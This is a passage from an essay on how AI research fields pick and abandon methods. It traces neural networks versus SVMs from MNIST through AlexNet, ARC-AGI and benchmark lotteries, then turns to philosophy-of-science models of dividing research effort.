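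In 1998 the best SVM and the best neural system differed by only ten errors on the 10,000 MNIST test images, a slim basis for choosing a research agenda. At an error rate of 0.8%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.008 \times 0.992 / 10{,}000}$, or about nine images. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than that suggests, because both systems were tested on the same images and tended to get the same ones wrong. *Cold Case*, by Yadav and Bottou, recovered 50,000 MNIST test digits that had never been distributed and retested classifiers on them. The error rates shifted slightly and the ranking broadly held, which the paper attributes to comparing classifiers on the same digits.

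Four years later, *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines* (DeCoste and Schölkopf, 2002) reported a record-low MNIST error with an SVM. A convolutional network took the record back the next year. By 2012, neural networks held a clear lead, with as few as 27 errors (Deng, 2012, *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digit Images for Machine Learning Research*).

MNIST showed that SVMs were much better than ordinary neural networks, though not that they were better than the best ones, and the comparison with ordinary networks probably mattered more to most researchers. A convolutional network has knowledge about images built into its design, whereas the plain SVM had none and would have scored just as well if somebody had scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. For a researcher with a few thousand medical records and no special architecture, the SVM was a sensible choice, and it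 came with better theory.

The networks needed less computation to run. A standard SVM needed about 14 million multiplications and additions to classify one digit, and a slimmed-down version needed 650,000, still about 60% more than LeNet-5. LeNet-5's error also kept falling as the Bell Labs group raised the number of training images from 15,000 to 60,000, which suggested that the networks had not reached their limit. SVMs were a justified choice of tool for the problems of the day, but the digit results gave little support to the idea that they had more room to improve than networks did.

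Neural networks did badly when LeCun and others tried them on larger, more complex images. Nobody then had enough labelled images or computing power to find out whether the method was flawed or just needed more of both.

### Who paid for the lean years

Paying customers helped neural networks survive. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how the US Postal Service supplied Bell Labs with training data because it wanted to automate ZIP code reading. In 1996 NCR built the laboratory's digit recogniser into commercial cheque-reading machines. At one point LeCun's system read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States. A product in daily use did not depend on academic fashion, but it funded little research outside the company.

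Public money for neural networks came largely from outside the main American AI centres. Hinton had moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he opposed American computer scientists' work on the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from governments, supported him there. In 2004 it backed a new programme, led by Hinton, that brought together LeCun (by then at New York University), Yoshua Bengio (Montreal) and others. The sums were small compared with later AI funding, but they paid for regular meetings between researchers whose papers had few other sympathetic readers. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, Switzerland, worked separately and set several of the later MNIST records.

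Neural networks then started winning at tasks with commercial uses. In 2009 Hinton and two students spent a summer applying them to speech recognition at Microsoft. Within months they had matched a system the company had been developing for more than a decade. Another of Hinton's students took the method to Google, which soon put it on Android phones. Neural networks also won competitions in recognising traffic signs and in screening molecules for possible drugs. Computer vision, which had the most famous contest, was therefore in some respects late to adopt them.

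### ImageNet in 2012

Fei-Fei Li began ImageNet at Princeton in 2007 with no particular interest in neural networks. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Li wanted pictures of every kind of object people commonly encounter, and took about 22,000 categories from a database of English words. A mentor told Li that the idea went much too far. Labelling the images with students would have taken more than 18 years, so Li's team hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and finished in about two, with three people checking each of 14 million images.

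The annual contest, which started in 2010, used a smaller set of about 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and the main score, top-5 error, was the share of images for which all five were wrong. SVM-based systems won the first two years. The 2011 winner barely improved on the first, and fewer teams entered that year. Li wondered whether the dataset was too much for the available algorithms.

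In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest. Its top-5 error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used hand-designed image features. The winning score came from averaging seven networks, two of which had also trained on ImageNet pictures from outside the contest. Without those two the error was 16.4%, so the extra data accounts for only about one point of a lead of nearly eleven. The test set had 100,000 images, so chance accounts for practically none of the lead.

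AlexNet's design was close to the one LeCun had used in the 1990s, but AlexNet had 60 million adjustable parameters, compared with about 60,000 in LeCun's 1998 network. A network that large needs many labelled examples, or it memorises its training images and does badly on new ones. ImageNet supplied about 1.2 million for training, but the team still had to add distorted copies of the images and switch off random units during training to limit memorisation.

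Training took five or six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which people bought to play video games. Each card had 512 small execution units working in parallel. Backpropagation consists largely of identical multiplications that a programmer can divide among such units, and software that Nvidia released in 2006 made this practical. On an ordinary processor, training would have taken too long to be worth trying.

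Koch and Peterson write that other families of methods could not exploit graphics processors or larger datasets as fully as neural networks could. A kernel SVM, for instance, compares pairs of training examples, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples. The computer scientist Sara Hooker later used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available machines. That description fits AlexNet, but it doesn't make the victory unfair, because every team could have bought the same graphics cards and the contest measured how well they labeled pictures.

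The contest showed how much neural networks improved with enough data and computing power, a question MNIST had left open. It could not show what the losing methods would have achieved on different hardware, or with a thousand images instead of a million. After Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence, LeCun stood up and called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision".

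### Did the rivals shrink?

Koch and Peterson tried to measure what happened to the other approaches. They searched the titles, abstracts and automatically assigned topics of about 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 for keywords belonging to five approaches. The papers came from 14 leading venues, including general AI conferences and specialist ones for vision, language and web search. Koch and Peterson then used LiteRate, a statistical method, to estimate the publication rate for each approach, with a range of uncertainty, and to identify when a rate changed by more than chance would explain.

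Work on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while the paper describes research on the other methods as "stagnant". Elsewhere it says these methods "effectively faded away", which sounds like a different finding. A footnote explains that both descriptions fit because the number of AI papers grows exponentially, so an approach with constant output becomes less relevant.

As with the alignment agendas in the first section, a method's share of a growing field can fall without the method losing researchers. If its output stays constant, it still has reviewers, software and students who can take it up again if circumstances change. If its researchers leave, it may have none of these within a decade, and funders would have to rebuild it, as they did with neural networks.

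A flat line could also mean that the SVM researchers kept using SVMs while nearly all newcomers chose neural networks, or that half of the SVM researchers switched and others replaced them. Telling these apart would require following individual authors from year to year, which a count of papers doesn't do. Keywords are also unreliable when a paper combines methods. For example, a 2007 system in the MNIST results used a trained network to extract features and an SVM to classify them, with an error of 0.54%, and could count towards either side.

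The choice of venues probably exaggerates the decline. Koch and Peterson point out that millions of data scientists and academics still use the older methods, often where training a deep network is impractical. Most of that work never appears at a leading AI conference. The counts are good evidence that neural networks came to dominate the field's most prestigious venues, but they don't show that researchers and practitioners abandoned the rivals.

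Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks encouraged conformity. For researchers who need a record score, the safest plan is to start from the current record-holder and change something small. A later version of their study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a feedback loop in which benchmarks rewarded large networks for their accuracy, and the networks were so opaque that researchers found it harder to judge them in any other way.

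### ARC-AGI: scaled models against program search

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a test in 2019 to resist this approach. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising examples should help little. Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to tackle the test. He sketched a solution based on program search, in which a computer tries short programs until it finds one that reproduces all the examples.

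Chollet was also doubtful about scale in general. In an interview with Koch and Peterson, he guessed that $10 billion training runs might produce models perhaps 20% better, and said the field would at some point have to explore new things.

Early results supported Chollet. The winning program in a 2020 public contest searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations and solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, while language models did very badly. Then the two approaches began to merge. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research solved about half of a public set by having OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle and keeping those that fitted the examples. That December a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with far more computation. Chollet accepted this as a real advance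 and suspected that o3 was in effect searching through possible solutions written in ordinary language.

Harder versions followed. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%. ARC-AGI-3, which tests systems in interactive environments, came out in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported that people could solve every environment while the leading models scored under 1%.

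Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation verified the run, which used a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%, below the 79% that Zvi Mowshowitz reported for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in his November 2026 review.

Large neural networks have therefore beaten hand-built program search in this contest so far. Chollet's forecast about scale looks too pessimistic, but the winners differ from the models that failed in 2020 in more than size. They use much more computation on each problem and can try several solutions before answering, which is close to what Chollet had recommended. The scores don't separate the effect of size from that of search, and the choice of setup alone changed Astra's score by almost 30 points.

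## By what steps does one result move money, people and prestige?

Neural networks won several contests before AlexNet without changing the field much. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, note that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team won four computer vision competitions with neural networks between May 2011 and September 2012. Other researchers switched in large numbers only after AlexNet, and by 2014 nearly every ImageNet entry was a neural network. A win can redirect a field only if people outside the winning team notice it, expect it to carry over to other problems, and change what they fund, study or build. Their choices may then give the winner advantages it lacked at the time of the contest.

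### A score that outsiders can read

Scientists usually judge new work through peer review, citation and adoption by other laboratories, which Koch and Peterson call "organic" evaluation. It weighs many qualities, such as novelty, robustness and cost, but it can take years, which frustrates funders who want to know now whether their money is producing anything. A benchmark score covers much less, but it is available immediately, and people who could not follow the paper can understand it.

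Researchers also found benchmark scores useful. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) draws on interviews with language-processing researchers, the older of whom remember conferences where "everybody knew each other". They date the rise of benchmarks in their field to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when statistical methods brought in many newcomers. Some saw benchmarks as a way to track progress once they could no longer do so through personal contacts.

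ImageNet was easy to understand and unusually large. Its better-established predecessor, PASCAL VOC, had only 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010. Dotan and Milli think ImageNet's size helped persuade people that a win there would generalise. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, said it was clear that anyone who did really well on ImageNet could solve image recognition. In 2019 a group of vision researchers observed that their field had long assumed, without testing it systematically, that better ImageNet models would be better at other visual tasks. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma, and that it took striking results on a widely understood benchmark to start changing minds.

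Some scores now reach people outside research. Moritz Hardt, in the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, writes that technology executives recite to shareholders their company's result on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI.

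### Why early luck can last

A good score attracts people to an approach, which can make it more attractive to whoever chooses next. A student who joins a popular approach finds supervisors, working software and reviewers who know the subject. Economists call this increasing returns. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) summarises the economist Brian Arthur's argument that, under increasing returns, chance events early in a technology's history can lock people into a design regardless of its merits. One of the paper's examples is nuclear power, where early military demand committed the industry to light-water reactors, a design less suitable for civilian use.

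In a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and maintaining an alternative. Society may benefit from having the alternative in reserve, but whoever maintains it gets only a small part of that benefit. Most researchers therefore work on the dominant technology, even if they all agree that somebody should maintain the alternative.

A Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, is a simple model of increasing returns. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, which stand for researchers using two equally good methods. Each newcomer draws a ball at random, then puts it back with another of the same colour. After $n$ draws, the chance that exactly $k$ of them were red is

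$$P(k)=\binom{n}{k}\,\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The fraction is the chance of each sequence with $k$ red draws, and the binomial coefficient counts those sequences. Every value of $k$ from 0 to $n$ is equally likely. As the urn fills, red's share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

If the first newcomer draws red, red has a 75% chance of ending up with the majority. In an urn that starts with 50 balls of each colour, the same draw raises red's chance only from 50% to 54%. A single early result should therefore matter more in a small field, such as a typical alignment agenda.

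In this urn, a colour with a 10% share can keep it indefinitely. For one colour to take over, returns must grow faster than adoption. That could happen if newcomers care about both the number of colleagues and the quality of the shared tools, and both improve as more people join. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. After a first red draw, the chance of another red is 4/5, then 9/10, then 16/17. Multiplying the whole series gives a chance of about 0.54 that blue never gains another ball, and eventually one colour or the other gets every new ball.

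Quality also affects the two urns differently. Suppose red is the better method, and each newcomer gives it twice the weight. In the first urn, red's share then approaches 100%, whatever happened early on. In the second, blue can still win permanently, and in about one run in ten every draw is blue from the start. Early luck can lock out a better method only if returns grow faster than adoption. Paper counts alone can't show which urn a research field resembles, because a method's share may also rise when its results improve.

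Klinger and colleagues found that most of the newcomers arrived after AlexNet. They collected 1.84 million preprints from many sciences, posted up to August 2020. Of those about AI, 94% appeared after 2012 and 60% after 2018. But graphics processors became cheaper and technology companies hired more researchers in the same years, so the dates do not show how many people came because of AlexNet's win. This step is the least well documented, because finding out why people chose as they did would take surveys of students or records of grant decisions.

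### Tools and hardware follow the winner

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that ideas win by suiting the available software as well as the hardware. Until the mid-1990s, most AI students learned LISP or Prolog, programming languages that handled logical expressions well and so suited symbolic AI. Neural networks were awkward to write in either, so most people working on them used lower-level languages. Most of the special-purpose AI computers of the 1980s were also better suited to logic programs.

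Graphics processors greatly reduced the hardware needed to train neural networks. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

Once neural networks were winning, companies built tools specifically for them. Facebook and Google developed free software, PyTorch and TensorFlow, that made networks much easier to create, and Nvidia began advertising its processors as accelerators for deep learning. According to an OpenAI analysis that Dotan and Milli reproduce, the computing power used to train the most important models doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterwards.

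Hooker reports that a new chip typically costs $30m to $80m and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods they expect to last. As a result, an unusual idea can look worse than it is. Capsule networks, for example, were meant to help image recognition cope better with rotated objects and with how parts fit together. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the accelerators most researchers used, because engineers had optimised those chips for multiplying matrices. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about the lack of efficient hardware for text diffusion, an alternative to the transformer networks behind most language models.

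These cases show that trying an unusual idea takes more resources. They don't show that the idea would have won on other machines. Capsule networks, for example, might have disappointed on any chip, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to model what would have happened on different hardware.

Experience with the winning method accumulates too. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a mature baseline inherits years of tuned settings and training recipes, much of which a new approach has to recreate before anyone can compare the two. This experience helps the older method only if the people running the comparison use it. With the optimizers in the first section, researchers had neglected the baseline.

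### What reviewers ask of a newcomer

According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021), almost every machine learning researcher eventually gets complaints from reviewers that their method was not tested on a particular dataset or did not set a record there. Researchers learn to choose the tests reviewers expect. Dehghani and colleagues looked at papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and found that all of them used GLUE, a collection of language tasks. Seven of GLUE's eight tasks require a model to relate two or more pieces of text, for example by deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Transformers are well suited to this because they can compare each word in one text with each word in the other.

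Anyone who starts working on a benchmark late also has to learn its tricks. On GLUE, researchers found that training first on one large dataset greatly improved scores on two smaller ones, and this became standard practice. A new method that could not use this trick started at a disadvantage, even if its basic idea was better.

Lotfi and colleagues give machine translation as an example of the resulting delay. Researchers were already trying neural translation in 1997, but statistical systems dominated until about 2014. Lotfi and colleagues say a new approach had to become "one-shot competitive", meaning able to match the mature systems at once. They accept that benchmarks eventually confirmed that neural translation was better. But neural translation also lacked the data and computing power it needed and may have been worse for much of that time, which weakens the delay as evidence against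 reviewers.

Reviewers do not always insist on a benchmark record. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, explicitly did not claim better samples than existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. Some language-processing conferences have since told reviewers that failing to set a record is not a valid reason for rejection, presumably because some reviewers were treating it as one.

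The choice of tasks can also decide who wins. Dehghani and colleagues recalculated the rankings from existing results on several benchmarks, using different sets of tasks.

| Benchmark | Models | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (language) | About 55 | Used 4 of the 8 tasks, in all 70 combinations | 6 different winners |
| VTAB (images) | 32 | Compared each of the 19 tasks with the overall ranking | Average rank correlation of about 0.6, and negative for some tasks |
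| Long Range Arena (long inputs) | 11 | Ranked the models on each of five tasks separately | 4 different winners, none of them the overall winner |

Dehghani and colleagues call this the benchmark lottery. The results are a good reason not to treat a narrow first place as important, but they are less damaging to benchmarks than the name suggests. The rank correlation in the table is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. At 0.6, the two rankings put about four out of five pairs of models in the same order. Many of the SuperGLUE models were variations on a single design, so small changes could easily reorder them. Whole families of methods may differ by much more, as AlexNet and its rivals did.

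### Did the winner also change the test?

Dotan and Milli make a more fundamental objection, that the result of a contest depends on how much data the organisers provide. Method A may be more accurate when data are scarce and method B when they are plentiful, so neither is simply better. Neural networks usually resemble method B, doing best when both data and computing power are plentiful. Dotan and Milli argue that the rise of neural networks encouraged researchers to run evaluations in conditions that suited these networks. This had political consequences, because such evaluations favour organisations that can afford the computers and collect the data, sometimes by compromising people's privacy.

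Dotan and Milli conclude that ImageNet did not straightforwardly show neural networks to be better, and that how people compare types of model depends on which type they are committed to. The first claim is reasonable if "better" means better under all conditions. The second is harder to accept for ImageNet. The contest had used its huge dataset and accuracy score for two years before AlexNet, so neural networks won under rules that nobody had written for them. Their argument works better for the following years, when researchers built ever larger tests and paid less attention to what a method could do with a thousand examples.

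If researchers were crowding into one approach, AI research should have become less varied. Klinger and colleagues tested this by using software to sort the words in their AI papers into more than 500 topics. One of their measures of diversity was

$$D=\sum_{i\neq j} p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of research on topic $i$ and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between topics $i$ and $j$, which is larger if they rarely appear in the same paper. $D$ is high when research is spread evenly over topics that have little to do with one another.

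Klinger and colleagues found that the variety of topics in AI research rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017. The rise is evidence against the idea that AlexNet narrowed the field at once, but the study did not measure the variety of methods. Topics probably became more varied because people were applying neural networks to many new subjects, including medicine and security, though topics connected with symbolic AI lost share. A field can therefore study more varied topics while relying more heavily on one technique. The data stop in 2020, before the boom in chatbots.

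Research involving companies was less diverse than other research in every comparison of equal-sized samples. The difference was less clear when Klinger and colleagues compared individual organisations and adjusted for how much each published. On the two measures that account for how evenly research is spread, only three of their twelve estimates were more than twice the standard error. Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest institutions, alongside Google and Microsoft, so the narrowing was not limited to companies.

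### Was the winner simply better?

The simplest alternative explanation is that people moved to neural networks because the networks worked. Hardt's essay contains the best evidence for this. Models that do well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, also tend to do well on ImageNet, and the ImageNet ranking carries over to many other datasets. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from messy web material, making it as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. When they retrained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. It would probably have changed if the original winners had been decided by luck in the choice of pictures.

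However, nearly all of those models were neural networks, and ImageNot was designed to match ImageNet in size. The experiment shows that the contest ranked neural networks reliably when data were plentiful. It provides little evidence about how neural networks compare with other methods when data are scarce, which was Dotan and Milli's concern.

Hardt also thinks rankings have become less stable with language models. Nobody outside the companies knows what they train their models on, so a worse model may score higher because its training data included more material resembling the test. Many current benchmarks average dozens of tasks, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the leaders. Dehghani and colleagues also found unstable rankings in collections of tasks.

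Benchmarks also helped neural networks when the approach was unpopular, because reviewers and funders who disliked it could dismiss an argument more easily than AlexNet's score. The statistician David Donoho, as summarised by Lotfi and colleagues, credits much of the field's speed to "frictionless reproducibility", the combination of shared data, shared code and open competition. It lets researchers check and extend a stranger's work with hardly any coordination. Benjamin Recht replied that the field therefore behaves like a huge genetic algorithm, concentrating on goals where small improvements are possible and ignoring the others. Both descriptions seem right.

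Fields without agreed tests have these problems too. Research on recommender systems, which suggest products or films, has no standard way to split the data or score the results. Dehghani and colleagues report that authors choose setups that suit their own methods, and that in one case methods swapped ranks when the metric changed. They also cite a finding that information retrieval stagnated for about a decade because researchers kept comparing new methods with weak baselines.

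### Computing power and publicity

Companies probably amplified the shift to deep learning and influenced its direction, but they did not start it by outspending everyone else. AlexNet came from a university team with two graphics cards. The fifteen companies that published most in Klinger and colleagues' data took part in about a quarter of AI papers from 2015 to 2019, down from nearly 60% in the mid-2000s, when there were far fewer papers. The explanation that industry took over the field because it had the computers fits the later years better than the start. Koch and Peterson credit deep learning's rise to data and computers rather than to any major intellectual advance, and add that big technology firms began to replace government as the main outside influence on AI.

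Publicity may matter more now than it did in 2012. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) concludes that the benchmarks companies highlight in model releases work more as flexible marketing stories than as standardised measurements.

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the company's Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Publicity alone does not sustain an approach. Deep Blue's victory was far more famous than AlexNet's, but chess search did not stay important to AI for long.

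### Telling the explanations apart

Close contests would help test whether researchers follow prestige or evidence of quality. When two methods finish almost level, their order is partly chance, so they should be about equally good. If the winner then gains many more researchers, the cause is more likely to be prestige than quality. If both grow at similar rates and only large victories attract more researchers, the field is responding to evidence. Economists study narrowly won elections this way, and old leaderboards and publication records contain much of the data needed.

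It is harder to tell whether a method won because it was better or because of its accumulated advantages. Researchers would have to give the losing method the same tuning, suitable software and, ideally, suitable hardware, then rerun the contest with several amounts of data. If it still lost at every amount, they could fairly conclude that the winner was better. Retuning an optimizer takes weeks, but designing a chip for a method that nobody uses would cost tens of millions of dollars, so researchers will probably never run this experiment for some losing methods.

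Recommender systems are an easier comparison to study. Deep learning spread there without a standard leaderboard, so a field can change direction without a decisive benchmark of its own. Researchers may have found that neural networks worked better on their own data, or they may have been impressed by ImageNet. Knowing when each group switched, and what reasons it gave at the time, would help show which.

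## When is dropping a losing approach a mistake?

Nobody can pursue every idea, so it often makes sense to give up an approach that keeps losing. Premature abandonment means dropping an agenda when the evidence available at the time did not justify it, given the resources that continuing would have required and what it might have gained. Whether the approach eventually succeeded is not part of the definition, because the people making the decision could not have known that.

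In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher of science Kitcher (1990) thinks it was good for both chemistry and geology that a few people kept pursuing unpopular theories. By the 1790s nearly every chemist had rejected phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escaped from burning materials, but Joseph Priestley still defended it. In the 1920s and 1930s Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory that continents drift, although geophysicists had apparently shown that moving them would take impossibly large forces. Of the two, only du Toit turned out to be right.

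### Keeping a theory that has failed a test

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that scientists are often right to keep a theory that observations contradict. He judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, a programme is a series of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims. The core often makes no predictions without a "protective belt" of further assumptions, for instance about the masses of the planets. When a prediction fails, researchers keep the core and revise these assumptions.

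Copernicus's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun, for example, implied that the nearest stars should seem to shift slightly during the year. Nobody detected the shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after he published. Astronomers kept the theory anyway, and the shift turned out to be too small for their earlier instruments to measure.

To distinguish persistence from stubbornness, Lakatos called a programme progressive if each new version predicts unexpected facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if its supporters only explain away failures. His example, in his essay for Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), is Niels Bohr's model of the atom. In 1913 the model predicted the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, including some that nobody had yet observed. But under the model, hydrogen could not emit one series of lines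 that physicists attributed to it. Bohr proposed that the lines came from helium, and correctly predicted that they would appear in a tube containing only helium and chlorine. He had changed an assumption about the gas, kept his core idea and gained a new prediction.

Followers of Descartes tried to restate Newton's theory of gravity in terms of bodies pushing one another. Lakatos dismissed this as a linguistic exercise because it predicted nothing new.

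By this standard, a rising benchmark score doesn't make an AI method progressive, because researchers may have raised it by tuning. A successful prediction about untested conditions is better evidence. For example, LeCun's results on handwritten digits implied that his networks would improve with much more data, and AlexNet later confirmed this.

Lakatos set no deadline for a degenerating programme to recover. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit is useless for deciding when to abandon a programme.

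In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. He argued that scientists should accept the approach that has solved the most important problems so far, but can reasonably pursue a weaker one if it is making faster progress. A method that loses on a benchmark can therefore still deserve more work if it is improving faster than the winner.

### An example with two methods

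Suppose that method A scores 60 on a benchmark and can never score more than 80. Method B scores 50 but could eventually reach 95. Each unit of effort closes a tenth of the remaining gap between a method's score and its ceiling. After $u$ units, a method with starting score $s_0$ and ceiling $C$ scores

$$s(u)=C-(C-s_0)\times 0.9^{\,u}$$

The field has ten units of effort a year. It can give eight to A and two to B, or all ten to A, in which case B stays at 50.

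| End of year | A with 8 units a year | B with 2 units a year | A with all 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 1 | 71.4 | 58.6 | 73.0 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 71.1 | 79.2 |
| 5 | 79.7 | 79.3 | 79.9 |
| 6 | 79.9 | 82.3 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 80.0 | 89.5 | 80.0 |

With the split, B overtakes A early in the sixth year. If the field needs its best method after three years, A is about three-quarters of a point lower because of the split, and B is still seven points behind. If B's ceiling is 75, B never overtakes A.

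The field's main problem is that it doesn't know the ceilings. If it knew that B could reach 95, it would put all ten units into B at once and score 79.3 after one year. In the split, the field gives B two units a year mainly to find out how good B could be.

In this example, the field can learn within a year whether B has the higher ceiling. During the first year, two units raise B's score by 8.6 points if its ceiling is 95, but by only 4.8 if its ceiling is 75. If the field sees the larger gain, it can move all its effort to B and reach 90.6 by the end of the third year. If it sees the smaller gain, it can return to A and finish the third year just 0.2 points lower than it would have without the trial. For a field that cares only about its best score after three years, a one-year trial is worth making if the chance that B has the higher ceiling is more than about 2%. A three-year deadline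 therefore rules out the permanent split but leaves time for a short trial, while a one-year deadline rules out both.

Real methods are less predictable. Early gains may come from easy fixes, and a breakthrough may follow years without progress. Researchers also need time to switch methods. A one-year trial of neural networks in 1995 could not have shown how well they would perform when trained on a million labelled images.

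The example also shows a weakness in Laudan's rule. In the first year of the split, A gains more points than B, but B gains about three times as many per unit of effort. Gain per unit of effort seems the fairer measure of progress, and it favours B. That is correct if B's ceiling is 95, but the measure favours B even if the ceiling is 75, because a method that starts lower has more easy improvements left. Fast progress therefore justifies trying a method without giving much reason to expect it to win.

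### How many people should work on the weaker method?

Kitcher objects that Laudan's distinction makes little sense for a scientist working alone. Someone who wants true beliefs has no obvious reason to develop a theory that is probably false. Developing it becomes reasonable when other people are already working on the likelier theory and the group benefits from having people work on both.

To find the best division of labour, Kitcher imagines a ruler who can assign every scientist to a project. In one case, $N$ chemists want to discover the structure of a molecule, and there are two methods they could use. If $n$ people use method $i$, its chance of success is

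$$p_i\,(1-e^{-kn})$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of success with unlimited staff and $k$ measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the methods can't both succeed, so the ruler can add their chances. The best number of people for method 1, the more promising one, is then

$$n=\frac{kN+\ln p_1-\ln p_2}{2k}$$

If this is greater than $N$, everybody should use method 1. Suppose there are ten chemists, $p_1$ is 0.5, $p_2$ is 0.3 and $k$ is 0.3. The best split is six on method 1 and four on method 2, which gives a 63% chance of success. Putting all ten on method 1 gives 48%, because the last few people add very little. But if $k$ is 0.03, so that progress needs far more people, all ten should use method 1.

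Personal ambition can produce a similar split without a ruler. Suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone who uses the successful method is equally likely to get it. Each person's chance of winning falls as more people use the same method. With the original numbers, nobody gains by switching once seven people use the better method and three use the other, and the group's chance of success is 62%.

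Ambition is less effective at drawing researchers away from a popular method if the alternative needs a critical mass. One person who switches achieves almost nothing alone, so nobody switches. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can solve this problem by moving a whole group at once. But if a method needs the entire workforce to reach its potential, the field does best by concentrating on the more promising method. Some alignment agendas have only a handful of researchers, and splitting those researchers up could leave every group too small to be useful.

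For rival theories, one of which is true, Kitcher finds that dividing the community is better when

$$p\,u_2 > (q_1-q_2)\,u_1$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities that each theory is true, and $p$ is the chance that the true one overcomes its current problems if enough people work on it. Putting everyone on the true theory from the start has value $u_1$, and putting everyone on the false one has value $-u_1$. If the community splits between the theories and later settles which is true, it gets a smaller value, $u_2$.

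When $p$ is one half and a late answer is worth half as much as an early one ($u_2 = u_1/2$), the community should divide if the two theories' probabilities are 55% and 45%, but concentrate on the more likely theory if they are 80% and 20%. It should also concentrate at 55% and 45% if the matter is so urgent that a late answer is worth only a tenth as much.

These results depend on the details of the models. In a project called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon argue that slightly weakening two of the assumptions undermines the claim that competition for priority produces the best split. *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* argues that Weisberg and Muldoon's own model doesn't show that dividing the work is better. Kitcher's models help identify what matters (the size of the workforce, how quickly effort produces results,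 and the gap between the methods), but they can't determine how many people should work on a real agenda.

### Can sharing less information help?

In Kitcher's models, everyone knows the chances of success. Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) considers scientists who must learn those chances from experience, and finds that a group can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results.

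The model works like a group of doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug works half the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better, then updates that opinion using the results from a fixed group of colleagues. Using the old drug produces no evidence about the new one, so if unlucky results with the new drug persuade every doctor to use the old one, they never discover their mistake.

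When every doctor sees every result, one unlucky batch of results can lead the whole group to drop a new drug. If the doctors form a ring and each one sees only two neighbours' results, the bad news spreads slowly. A few doctors keep using the drug, and their later results can lead the others to take it up again.

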